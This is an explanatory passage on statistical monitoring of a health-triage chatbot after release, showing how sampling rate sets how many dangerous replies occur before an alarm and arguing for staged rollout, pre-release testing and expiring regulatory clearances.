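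Whether the exchange is sound depends on how many people a fault would harm before someone stops it. Suppose people have 10,000 conversations a week with the urgency chatbot, and clinicians read a random 100 of them. The tolerable rate of dangerous advice is one in 1,000 conversations, but the true rate is one in 100. If the clinicians raise the alarm when they find at least two dangerous replies in 300 conversations, they have an 80 percent chance of catching the problem. If the true rate were tolerable, they would have a 4 percent chance of raising a false alarm. Reading 300 conversations takes three weeks, during which the chatbot gives dangerous advice about 300 times.

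If the failure were 100 times rarer, with a tolerable rate of one in 100,000 and a true rate of one in 10,000, the clinicians would have to read 30,000 conversations. That would take nearly six years, and about 300 people would again receive dangerous advice. This number stays the same because the clinicians need about three dangerous replies in their sample and read only one conversation in 100.

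| Share of conversations that clinicians read | Dangerous replies before the alarm |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 300 |
| 10% | About 30 |
| 100% | About 3 |

A developer can monitor much more safely by first offering the chatbot to a few people who together have 100 conversations a week, so that the same clinicians can read all of them. The clinicians still find the common fault in three weeks, but after about three dangerous replies instead of 300. The developer can then admit more users in stages. The rare fault would still take nearly six years to find, so for failures that are both rare and deadly, monitoring cannot replace a safeguard or evidence from before release. Monitoring is also a poor substitute for easy tests before release. Clinicians could have found the common fault by reading 300 conversations with actors, without putting any patient at risk.

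The clinicians must also be able to recognise the harm. They can see that the chatbot told someone with chest pain to stay at home, but not a symptom that the person never mentioned because the chatbot failed to ask. To find such cases, someone has to contact a sample of users later and ask what happened to them. Harms that take years to appear, such as a cancer that grows after false reassurance, would be discovered too late to protect most of the people exposed.

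Finally, someone must have the power and a reason to withdraw the device. Once thousands of people rely on a device, its manufacturer loses money by withdrawing it, and a regulator has to prove that something is wrong. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. A device without that data would then come off the market instead of staying in use, as it does under an open-ended clearance.
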